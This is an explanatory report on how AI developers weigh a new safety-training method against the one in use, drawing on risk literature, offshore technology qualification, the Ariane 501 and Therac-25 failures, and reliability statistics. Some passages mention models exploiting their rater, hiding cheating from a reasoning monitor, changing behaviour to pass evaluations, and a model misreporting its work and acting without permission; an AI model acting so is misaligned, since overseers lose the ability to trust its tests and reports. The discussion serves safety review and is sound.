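# Weighing a new AI method against the existing one in safety reviews: novelty, unproven components and the risk of keeping what is in use

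## What does a safety review of a new method decide?

A safety review is a structured decision on whether a system or method is safe enough to adopt, change or keep in use. Regulators have long demanded such reviews for nuclear plants and railways, and AI developers now run their own. Under the process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, a model needs one review before it moves from research to use by the company's employees, and another before it goes to outside users. A review usually begins because someone proposes something new, and it can easily leave out the risk of keeping what is already in use.

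Suppose a laboratory trains its models for safety with method A, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answers they rate highly. A researcher proposes method B, in which a second model rates the answers against a written set of rules. The reviewers list what could go wrong with B. The second model may misread the rules, and the model being trained may pick up the second model's mistakes or learn to exploit it. The reviewers reject B because the list is long and there is little evidence about B.

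The next morning the laboratory goes on training with A. The reviewers' form covered only the new method, and the minutes record no decision about A, but the meeting settled that A would stay. A is also risky, because human raters get tired and can reward an answer that sounds right over one that is correct. As long as the laboratory keeps training models, each new one gets its safety training from one method or the other, so the reviewers were choosing between two risky options.

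Risk researchers made this point long before it was applied to AI. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, observed that people choose courses of action, whose consequences may include risks, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. Someone who decides to drive somewhere has accepted the risks because of the trip's purpose, and those risks "need not be acceptable in any absolute sense". The driver might take on more risk to pass a slow car, or reduce it by waiting until well after the bars close to drive home, if waiting is little trouble. A 1980 report by Fischhoff and others for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, had already described acceptable-risk problems as decisions between alternatives, and had concluded that no all-purpose number could express acceptable risk for a society. On this view, the finding that B's risk is unacceptable is incomplete until someone says what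 the laboratory will do instead.

### Hazard, risk and baseline

The reviewers' list for B is a list of hazards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The UK's product safety regulator, OPSS, defines hazard the same way and notes that the term covers processes as well as products and substances, so a training method can itself be a hazard.

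The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of "risk", including the unwanted event itself, its cause and its probability. In many disciplines, the standard technical meaning is expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by a measure of its severity. ISO/IEC's "combination" is looser and lets someone treat a small chance of a catastrophe as worse than its expected harm. This report uses the looser sense for A and B.

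A reviewer can learn little about risk by counting hazards. B's list may be longer than A's only because the reviewers set out to write one for B. According to ISO/IEC, the probability of harm also depends on the amount of exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. A is likely to look worse than its reputation on exposure, because the laboratory uses it on every model it trains. Even a rare fault in A therefore has many chances to do harm, whereas B might at first be used on only one small model in a research environment.

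A is the existing system, which stays in use if the reviewers reject B. The baseline is the situation against which reviewers compare a proposal's risk. The obvious baseline for B is the laboratory's future if it keeps using A, but reviewers could also choose A with its known faults repaired, or a pause in training. The choice can reverse the verdict, because B adds risk compared with a pause but may reduce it compared with A. AI developers call the difference between a proposal's risk and the baseline's the marginal risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers measure it from very different baselines.

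Even with A added, the form may leave out other options. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, give the example of analysts in the 1970s who compared coal with nuclear power but did not consider slowing the growth of demand for electricity, which was another way to have enough generating capacity. A laboratory that compares only A and B could similarly overlook a better third option.

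### Absolute and comparative tests

An absolute test compares risk with a fixed limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly lack such limits. They instead set capability thresholds, levels of model performance that trigger extra safeguards, using a model's capabilities as a proxy for the harm it is likely to cause.

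A comparative test measures a new system's risk against that of a named alternative. A common test for self-driving cars is that they must be at least as safe as a human driver. European transport regulation has a similar principle that a new system must not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art.

Either test can be part of a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. An objective can be absolute. In one that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the system's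 yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must not exceed one in ten million. An objective can also be comparative, as with the self-driving car. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the decision-makers.

A safety case covers one system and starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. That is a sensible burden to place on B, but A carries it only if somebody once wrote a safety case for A, which is unlikely in AI. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for building safety cases are nascent, and that the few developers who use them cover only partial or specific risks. Even a comparative objective uses A only as a baseline, so B's sponsors have to show that B is no worse than A without anyone having to show that A is safe.

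Buhl and colleagues offer a partial remedy: they want developers to keep a safety case up to date for as long as the system is in use. The case could expire after two years, for example, and certain events would require a revision, such as the discovery of a new way to get around the safeguards. A laboratory that had done this for A would already have an up-to-date safety case for A when it reviewed B.

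Without such a case, the outcome depends heavily on which test the reviewers apply. Suppose, unrealistically, that the laboratory knows the exact risk of both methods and has set a limit. Leaving ties aside, there are six possible orderings of the two risks and the limit. The last column shows which method the laboratory ends up with if it applies the absolute test to B and does nothing else.

| The risks | Absolute test of B | Comparative test of B against A | Method in use afterwards |
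|---|---|---|---|
| B lower than A, both under the limit | Pass | Pass | B |
| B under the limit, A over it | Pass | Pass | B |
| B lower than A, both over the limit | Fail | Pass | A, the riskier |
| A lower than B, both under the limit | Pass | Fail | B, the riskier |
| A under the limit, B over it | Fail | Fail | A |
| A lower than B, both over the limit | Fail | Fail | A, still over the limit |

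In the third row, B would make the laboratory's models safer than they are now, but not safe enough to meet the limit, so the reviewers reject it. The laboratory then continues with A, which exceeds the same limit by more, even though nobody has misjudged a probability. A would also fail the test, but the reviewers don't apply it to A because no one proposed A this year. In the last row, A is safer than B but still too dangerous to use.

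Defenders of absolute tests are right that a laboratory should train with neither method if both exceed the limit. Some laboratories do stop. OpenAI, for example, writes that it has paused internal training and held back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But this defence of absolute tests works only if the laboratory also applies the limit to A and will act on the result. If it tests only B, rejects it and returns to A, it will be using the more dangerous of the two methods.

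The standards literature supports reassessing A. ISO/IEC holds that people should review the tolerable level of risk when developments in technology or knowledge make further improvement economically feasible. Fischhoff notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety, used "tolerable" for risks that people accept for the time being, until a more attractive trade-off is available. If B could credibly offer such a trade-off, reviewers have a reason to reassess A, whatever they conclude about B.

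A single decision can rest on both a comparative test and an absolute one. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave comparative reasons. The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment (how well a model keeps to what people want of it). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's own later account suggests an absolute test, since it refers to meeting the company's safety standards. Both reasons supported dropping the release. If GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on its predecessor but still fallen short of the standard, the two tests would have given different results, and OpenAI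 would have had to say whether the predecessor met the standard.

### Two ways to be wrong

Reviewers can only estimate the two risks. If their estimates are wrong, the laboratory may adopt B when it is worse than A, or reject B when it is better.

Statisticians call it a type I error to conclude that there is an effect when there is none, and a type II error to miss an effect that exists. Which label applies to a mistake in a safety review depends on the claim the reviewers set out to prove. Wrongly adopting B is a type I error if the claim is "B is safer than A", but a type II error if the claim is "B is more dangerous than A". This choice matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the usual scientific standards of significance protect against type I errors but not type II errors. Reviewers who demand scientific proof that B is safer before switching are therefore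 well protected against adopting a worse method, but have almost no protection against rejecting a better one.

The encyclopedia also describes a case in which engineers suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine but aren't certain. Caution plainly should win here, because it is better to delay the flight and find that the engine was in good shape than to fly with one that malfunctions. Rejecting a doubtful new method is only partly like this, though many people picture it that way. An aircraft on the ground can't crash, but rejecting B leaves the existing method in use, which is closer to moving the passengers to another aircraft whose engine nobody has checked today.

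The two mistakes also differ in who finds out. When a laboratory adopts a worse method, its staff are watching the new method, and any failures that surface will count against it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, with a new model rather than a new training method. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. But Buhl and colleagues warn that AI systems may change their behaviour strategically to pass evaluations. A bad method that produced such models could go unnoticed for a long time.

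When a laboratory rejects a better method, it usually sees no evidence of its mistake. Because B isn't running, it neither causes nor prevents incidents. A's failures continue at their usual rate, and staff log them as faults of a particular model or as misuse by a customer. Hardly anyone will trace them to a review of B, and the people they harm have probably never heard of B. The researcher who proposed B may suspect that rejecting it was a mistake, but she can't demonstrate this unless another laboratory adopts B or her own tries it on a small scale alongside A.

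The National Academies report a similar complaint about government reviews. They recall that billions of dollars went into assessing the risks of permanently disposing of nuclear waste at one site, when many people believed it would have been more productive to assess the risks of temporary storage and debate the permanent solution more thoroughly. The example shows that a great deal of effort can go into the risks of a proposal while the risks of the interim arrangement get less attention than many people think they deserve, though their opinion doesn't show that temporary storage was the greater danger.

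The laboratory's choice raises two questions. The first is how reviewers should weigh the risk of switching to B against the risk of staying with A, when A has been used for years and B has had little or no use. The answer depends partly on distinguishing novelty from lack of evidence, since an old method can still be unproven under the conditions in which people now use it. The second question is whether reviewers see both risks or only the risk of the proposed change.

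## Is a new method the same as an unproven one?

The reviewers who rejected B complained that it was new and that there was little evidence about it. Novelty is how far a method differs from what people have used before, and a reviewer can judge it by comparing descriptions of A and B. A component is unproven if nobody has shown how it behaves under the conditions in which the laboratory will use it. To judge that, a reviewer needs test results or operating records, and needs to know how closely the conditions they were collected under match the planned ones.

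A method can be proven in this sense and still be bad. If the laboratory has measured how often A rewards a confident but wrong answer, and the rate is high, then A's behaviour is proven and bad, though the reviewers at least know about the flaw they would be keeping.

### Four combinations

Suppose the laboratory uses method A to train a model that answers short questions in English, and staff have compared the raters' scores with experts' checks for several years. A is then both old and proven for this use, because staff know how often the raters are wrong and on which kinds of question.

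Now the laboratory uses A on a model that works for hours on a programming project. The raters see the finished program and a summary, but not the thousands of steps the model took. Nobody has checked whether raters can catch a harmful step in the middle of a long task, so A is unproven for this use even though it is an old method. OpenAI's tests of its model for long tasks had a similar gap.

When the researcher proposes B, it is both new and unproven, having been tested in only one experiment on a small model. It could become well tested while still being new. The laboratory might train twenty models with each method, at the planned size and on the planned tasks, and pay outsiders to look for ways a model could exploit the second model's mistakes. B would still be new, since no released model would have been trained with it, but the reviewers might know more about B in its planned use than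 about A.

Most real methods are proven for some uses and not for others, so the answer depends on how much their sponsors claim. *RAIL* (2026), which describes a classifier for the maturity of AI technologies, grades each technology against the claim made for it. If the claim is broad and the evidence is narrow, the technology gets the level that the evidence supports for the broad claim, which is generally lower. If the description limits its own scope, the grader stays within that limit. "A makes models safe" would therefore score poorly, while "A makes short English answers more accurate" might score well. This rule doesn't depend on a method's age, so reviewers could apply it to both A and B.

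### Proven parts in an untested combination

A method is harder to judge when every part has good evidence behind it but nobody has tried the parts together. Suppose a laboratory has a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of cheating, and a training method that penalises reasoning that looks dishonest. Each has worked well alone. If the laboratory uses both, training could teach the model to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and the monitor would miss cheating it used to catch. The evidence for each part alone would not reveal this problem. OpenAI suspected an interaction of this general kind in its 2025 GPT-4o update, which combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually.

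Engineers in other fields treat the combination as needing its own evidence. *The Habitable Worlds Observatory Technology Development Plan* (2026), written for a future space telescope, counts a technology as new if integrating it requires more than engineers have already demonstrated, even if nothing else about it is new. The IEC's specification for qualifying technology (2020) grades readiness for integration on a separate scale from the readiness of the technology itself.

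Taken literally, this would make almost every AI system new, because developers constantly combine old parts in slightly different ways. Reviewers can narrow the work by jointly testing only the parts that affect one another, which would exclude a change to the colour of the chat window. In the example, the monitor and the training method both depend on the model's written reasoning, so they need to be tested together.

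### How the offshore industry grades technology

Oil and gas companies have a formal procedure for such questions, called technology qualification. Ahluwalia (2018), in *Managing New Technology Risks*, describes it as gathering enough evidence to be reasonably confident that a technology will work within stated limits. His presentation explains DNV-RP-A203, a recommended practice from DNV, a classification society that checks ships and offshore structures against technical rules.

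Under this practice, engineers grade each part of a system on two axes and combine the two grades into a class from 1 to 4.

| Application | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited experience | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Class 1 technology is proven and brings no new technical uncertainties, so the normal design process is enough. Class 2 brings new technical uncertainties, class 3 new technical challenges, and class 4 demanding new technical challenges. For technology that needs qualifying, engineers list the ways each part could fail and rank them by likelihood and consequence. They then choose an analysis or test for each failure mode and compare the results with criteria set beforehand. The class helps them decide which parts need the most work. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Recommended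 practice for Qualification of new technology and barrier elements* (2022) advises operators to grade novelty so they can concentrate on the parts where uncertainty is greatest.

The grid is symmetrical, so a proven technology in a new application gets class 3, as does a new technology in a known one. DNV GL's *Qualification of New Technology* (2012) states in its scope note that proven technology in a new environment is new technology, and that a system of proven components may be new if engineers assemble them in a novel way. The Norwegian regulator, Havtil, also counts known products used in a new way as new technology. On this grid, A would be in class 3 when the laboratory first used it for long programming tasks. After a limited trial on short questions, B would be in class 2 for further use on them.

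The heading "new or unproven" still mixes the two ideas. A new part with excellent laboratory results but no field history could start in the same column as an untested sketch. DNV has since moved away from defining the practice by novelty. From 2013, the practice's title no longer included "new", and its scope became technologies "not covered by existing, validated requirements", which can include old technologies as well as new ones.

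The US offshore regulator attaches duties to a simpler version of the grid. In BSEE's *Assessing the Use of New Technology on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2015), a drilling company sorts its proposal into one of four categories:

- Known technology in known conditions needs no additional risk assessment, and the company submits its usual application.
- Known technology in different or unknown conditions, such as drilling in ultra-deep water, needs a meeting with the regulator before the application, followed by a risk assessment. "Unknown" can simply mean that the company has no experience of the conditions, even if it knows what they are.
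- New technology in known conditions needs the same steps.
- New technology in different or unknown conditions, such as Arctic drilling with a capping stack (equipment for sealing a well that is out of control), also needs these steps, and BSEE expects these submissions to be the most complex.

In the last three categories, the company must show that the technology does not increase risk. If the technology affects a safety barrier, the company must also analyse whether the barrier will work. These requirements are sensible, but a company that wrongly classifies its conditions as "known" at the start skips the extra analysis that might have corrected the mistake.

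The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), another classification society, comes closer than DNV's grid to separating novelty from proof. It also has four categories, but they cover only kinds of novelty. ABS's *New Technology Qualification* (2018) distinguishes existing designs that push the present limits of marine or offshore use, existing designs in new applications, new designs in existing applications, and new designs in new applications. A design includes processes and procedures. ABS records the evidence separately, in five stages: feasibility, concept verification, prototype validation, system integration and operation. A design can therefore become "operationally qualified" and still be classed as new.

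None of the three schemes is designed to catch an old method that is used in the ordinary way but was never properly tested. A reviewer using DNV's grid might catch it by reading "proven" strictly. BSEE would let it through as known technology in known conditions, and it fits none of the ABS categories. Many of the methods that AI developers use every day may be of this kind.

### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

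One old function aligned the system before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Earlier Ariane rockets needed it to keep running so that the launch crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need this feature, but the project kept it for commonality with earlier rockets. The Board presumed that the engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless someone proved a change necessary.

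But Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, building up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and a number related to that velocity grew too large for the 16-bit integer the software converted it to. The engineers had found seven variables at risk of such an error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they wrongly reasoned that it was physically limited or had a large safety margin. When the conversion failed, the software shut its computer down, as the specification required. The backup ran identical software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

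No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have revealed this fault, because Ariane 4's trajectory could not push the number past the limit. The supplier had rigorously tested the equipment for environmental factors, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to meet, but nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the system's requirements.

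The Board found that engineers would have exposed the fault if they had fed the system simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Simulations of the complete flight could also have exposed it, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models instead of the real reference units, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. On DNV's grid, the old system on the new rocket would have been in class 3, as a proven technology in a new application.

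### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian state company AECL. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found that AECL's programmers had started from an earlier machine's software package, that of the Therac-6. They had also used some routines from the Therac-20, apparently without the quality assurance manager knowing.

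The hardware around the software had changed. AECL and a French partner had based the two earlier machines on designs that hospitals had already used without computer control. Those machines kept the standard hardware interlocks, which stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state, and the computer only added convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer, relied more on the software for safety, and chose not to duplicate all the earlier interlocks.

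The Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas. Its interlocks prevented injuries, and nobody recognised the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's record was therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together, but AECL kept the software and not all the interlocks.

AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 could not have found the problem because it left out remaining software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. The quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant hours of use. Leveson and Turner concluded that separate testing of the software had been minimal.

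They also found that race conditions, errors that depend on the exact timing of simultaneous tasks, played an important part in the accidents. The missing test was therefore probably to run the inherited software without the old interlocks, vary the speed and order of the operator's entries, and measure the beam. Even that might have missed an error that occurred only with rare timing. When AECL redesigned the machine after the 1987 recall, it added hardware safeguards against software errors.

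Leveson and Turner warn against blaming such accidents on a single cause, and reuse was only one of several here. But their general lesson about reuse is that safety is a quality of the system in which people use the software, not of the software itself. They call it naive to assume that software is safer because people have used it extensively, and add that rewriting all of it to get a clean and simple design may be safer in many cases.

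### Is novelty a good enough proxy?

A practical reviewer could accept all this and still prefer to go by novelty. Anyone can see in an afternoon that B is new, whereas grading the evidence for A and B could take months. Novelty and lack of evidence also tend to go together, since a method that nobody has used has no track record. Grading evidence takes time and effort even in an industry with an established procedure. Marine Technology News reported that DNV GL was looking for faster and more efficient ways to demonstrate confidence in subsea systems and to requalify technologies for reuse under slightly different conditions.

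The argument justifies using novelty to decide where to look first, roughly as the Norwegian association recommends, but not to decide what to reject. With little extra effort, a reviewer can set those priorities better by asking whether the model's size, its tasks, the safeguards around it or the other methods used with it have changed since somebody last showed that the method worked. The answer still requires judgement, but the reviewer can ask the question about A as easily as about B.

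Novelty works best as a proxy for being unproven when conditions are stable and people notice and record failures. An old method then accumulates relevant evidence, while a new one starts with little. The two accidents don't show how often these conditions hold, because they are famous for reuse that went wrong, and inquiry boards don't write about old software that keeps working in a new machine. They do show that long use can provide almost no evidence about a particular fault.

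The proxy gives false reassurance when the conditions of use have changed, as with Ariane, or when a safeguard that hid the faults has been removed, as with the Therac-25. AI developers should expect both. They apply familiar training methods to models that can do more than their predecessors and work for longer without supervision. A laboratory might also stop having people check a model's answers because they have been good for a year, even though the checking was part of the reason they were good.

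Treating novelty as a sign that a method is unproven gives a false alarm when the new method has already had the relevant tests, or when the change removes something dangerous. After the Ariane accident, the Board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function at lift-off. Before the accident, a reviewer who judged by novelty would have counted that change against the proposal because it altered flight software with a good record.

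## How should unproven components be counted, and what does a clean record show?

Suppose the reviewers stop judging by novelty and check what evidence exists for each part of both methods. Each method has ten parts, including the software that collects the ratings, the instructions for the raters, and the step that turns ratings into training. The reviewers find two unproven parts in A and three in B. To decide which method is riskier, they need more than this count. They also need to estimate how likely each part is to fail.

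Assume that one failed part is enough to spoil a training run. A method then works only if all its parts work. A part that fails with probability p₁ works with probability 1 − p₁. If the parts fail independently, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all k parts work is the product of their separate chances. The chance that at least one part fails is therefore:

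1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Suppose each proven part fails in 0.1% of training runs, each unproven part of A in 3%, and each unproven part of B in 2%.

| Method | Proven parts | Unproven parts | Calculation | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eight at 0.1% | Two at 3% | 1 − 0.999⁸ × 0.97² | 6.7% |
| B | Seven at 0.1% | Three at 2% | 1 − 0.999⁷ × 0.98³ | 6.5% |

B has more unproven parts but a slightly lower chance of failure. The reviewers should give this difference little weight, because it depends on guessed failure rates for parts that nobody has properly tested. If B's unproven parts failed in 2.5% of runs, B's total would be 8.0% and A would look better. Most of the risk in both methods comes from the unproven parts, so the reviewers should focus on checking the 3% and 2% estimates.

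### What the total leaves out

The formula treats all failures alike. One of A's unproven parts might fail by losing a batch of ratings, which staff would notice and replace. One of B's might fail by teaching the model to hide its mistakes. B would then be the riskier method despite its lower total. The reviewers can address this by calculating a separate total for each kind of harm. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of AI agents that act over many steps, reports a related finding, that a clean record puts an upper limit on the risk of a series of actions only when combined with a model of how much harm failures do.

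B's three unproven parts might well fail together, since all three depend on how well the second model understands the rules. The chance that at least one fails is 2% if they always fail in the same runs and 6% if no two ever fail in the same run. If their failures are independent, it is 5.9%, which is close to the worst case. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an invented example of a care robot whose three safety layers work with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. The chance that at least one layer fails is 21% if the layers fail independently, but it could be anywhere from 10% to 23% if nothing is assumed about dependence.

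Dependence between parts does much more damage when one part is there to catch another's failures. Suppose two monitors each miss 2% of a model's harmful actions. If they miss them independently, only 0.04% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 2% do. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if their failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

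Finally, the formula covers only failures of individual parts, not harm from parts that each work but interact badly, like the monitor and the training method in the earlier example. Ten parts make 45 pairs, most of which probably don't affect each other. The reviewers can add the pairs that do as separate entries, each with its own probability. They may find more of these pairs in B, or discover that nobody checked the ones in A.

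### What failure-free trials show

Often the only evidence of an unproven component's reliability is that someone tried it n times and it never failed. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the trials are independent and representative of real use. A component that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about 4.9% of the time. After 300 trials without a failure, reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%.

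*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives the general formula. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the probability of failure is approximately ln(1/α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of being misled. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. At 99% confidence, it is about 4.6/n.

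The IEC's standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, includes a table based on the same reasoning. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce it, though they object to the way people use such figures. For systems that act only when called on, the numbers are:

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
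|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The laboratory would need 150 clean trials to support "below 2%" for one of B's parts. It can run that many if each trial means feeding the part some stored answers, but probably not if each trial means training a whole model.

Bishop and Povyakalo show that, in a system that any failed part can bring down, the combined bound is 3 divided by the number of trials of the least-tested part. For B's three new parts, that is 2%, the same as the bound for each part alone. Adding the three bounds to get 6% is too pessimistic, because for all three parts to be failing 2% of the time, each would have had to get through its own 150 trials by luck, and the chance of that is about 1 in 9,000. The 2% bound holds even if the parts tend to fail together in use, but the tests must be independent,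 and the bound covers only failures that come from the parts.

The least-tested part therefore matters more than the number of unproven parts. If the laboratory ran 3,000 trials of each of two parts and 30 of the third, the combined bound would be 10%, and more trials of the first two would not lower it. If the system could survive the failure of any one of its three parts, the reviewers would divide 3 by the total number of trials of the two least-tested parts to get the bound, because in the worst case those two parts share a fault that a trial of either could have revealed.

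A bound on the failure probability that looks reassuring in the laboratory can still allow many failures in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that the expected number of failures is the failure probability multiplied by the number of queries. If a model answers a million requests a day, a failure probability just under 1% means nearly 10,000 expected failures a day.

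### Telling two low failure rates apart

Comparing A with B is harder still. Suppose models trained with A give a harmful answer to 0.1% of requests, and B's sponsors claim that B halves this. They put 520 harmful prompts to a model trained with B and get no harmful answers. Under the 3/n rule, this result supports only the claim that B's rate is below about 0.6%, so B could still be several times worse than A.

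*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same numbers. The 520 is the size of AdvBench, a public set of such prompts. With that many prompts, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so a reviewer who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should still give the higher one a 44% chance. By Kaur's formula, a clean result would need about 6,000 answers to be 20 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

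The calculation assumes that testers work through a fixed list of prompts. Kaur also considers skilled testers who adapt their attack to the model. If these testers could get harmful output from 90% of risky models but only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list. These percentages are invented, and a laboratory would need to measure its testers' success rates on models known to be risky or acceptable before relying on such figures. The example shows why reviewers should ask how testers looked for failures as well as how many trials they ran. If testers succeed against 90% of models whether or not the models are risky, their failure to get harmful output from B is no evidence that B is safe.

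### The limits of testing for very high reliability

When a failure could be catastrophic, it becomes impossible to run enough trials. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. They calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure as t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, but only a 9% chance of running for another 10,000.

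Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is far beyond what testing can show. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion, and one computer would take about 114,000 years to run that long. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this limit leaves a roughly 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so it isn't absurdly strict. AI safety objectives can be just as far beyond what testing can show. Buhl and colleagues sketch a limit of one in ten million a year, which would take about 30 million system-years without failure to show at 95% confidence.

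Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose engineers repaired faults during testing. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

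The developers' good record gives only limited assurance about their next model. Suppose a laboratory has used method A for ten models and all ten turned out safe. If each model is an independent trial and the reviewers started with no opinion about A, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next model will be safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't be. The ten models may have answered billions of requests between them, but they count as only ten trials of the claim that A produces safe models. Even 11/12 is generous, because the next model will differ from the other ten, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

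Software can still be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches that had met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but they argue that people learned this from long use of many copies and could not have established it beforehand. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, assessors were never to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, which left other safety mechanisms to provide any further reliability needed.

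### When the conditions change

A change of conditions, as with Ariane 5, also weakens a clean record, and the 3/n rule can show by how much. Suppose a model trained with A passes 300 tests, made up of 270 short questions and 30 long programming tasks. If customers use it in the same proportions, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. If they use it only for long tasks, just 30 tests are relevant and the bound rises to 10%, though the model hasn't changed or failed. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* provides a way to estimate the bound when the mix of demands in use differs from the mix in testing.

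Reviewers can make that correction only if they know which kinds of demand matter. Littlewood and Strigini observed that operating systems were much more reliable at some sites than others, and that nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes a similar claim about AI models, as its title indicates. If that is right, a single overall failure rate could hide a group of users for whom the model often fails.

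Daniels and Tudor doubt that statistics of this kind are suitable for software at all. Suppose a program adds one to a counter each time it runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter overflows on the 65,536th run. An observer who had seen 65,535 correct runs would be very confident in the program just before it failed. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without failure for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives no evidence about what a copy does in its second hour.

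Defenders of the statistics accept that a program always fails in the same way in exactly the same circumstances, but argue that its failures can still be treated as random because nobody knows when those circumstances will arise. This seems right for a protection system that resets after each use, but Daniels and Tudor's examples give reason to doubt it for systems that keep memories or run for a long time. An AI agent in its fifth hour on a task may be in a state that no one-hour test has produced, however many copies of the agent the laboratory ran.

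They also hold that a change to the software restarts the count, unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier results. If this rule were applied to AI, A would lose much of its advantage. A laboratory that has used A for years has changed the model many times, so some of A's record comes from models that nobody uses any more.

### What the old record says about the replacement

Still, the laboratory would waste useful evidence if it ignored everything it knew about A when reviewing B. If B is A with a known fault repaired, A's record is surely relevant. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much an assessor can claim from such a record in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

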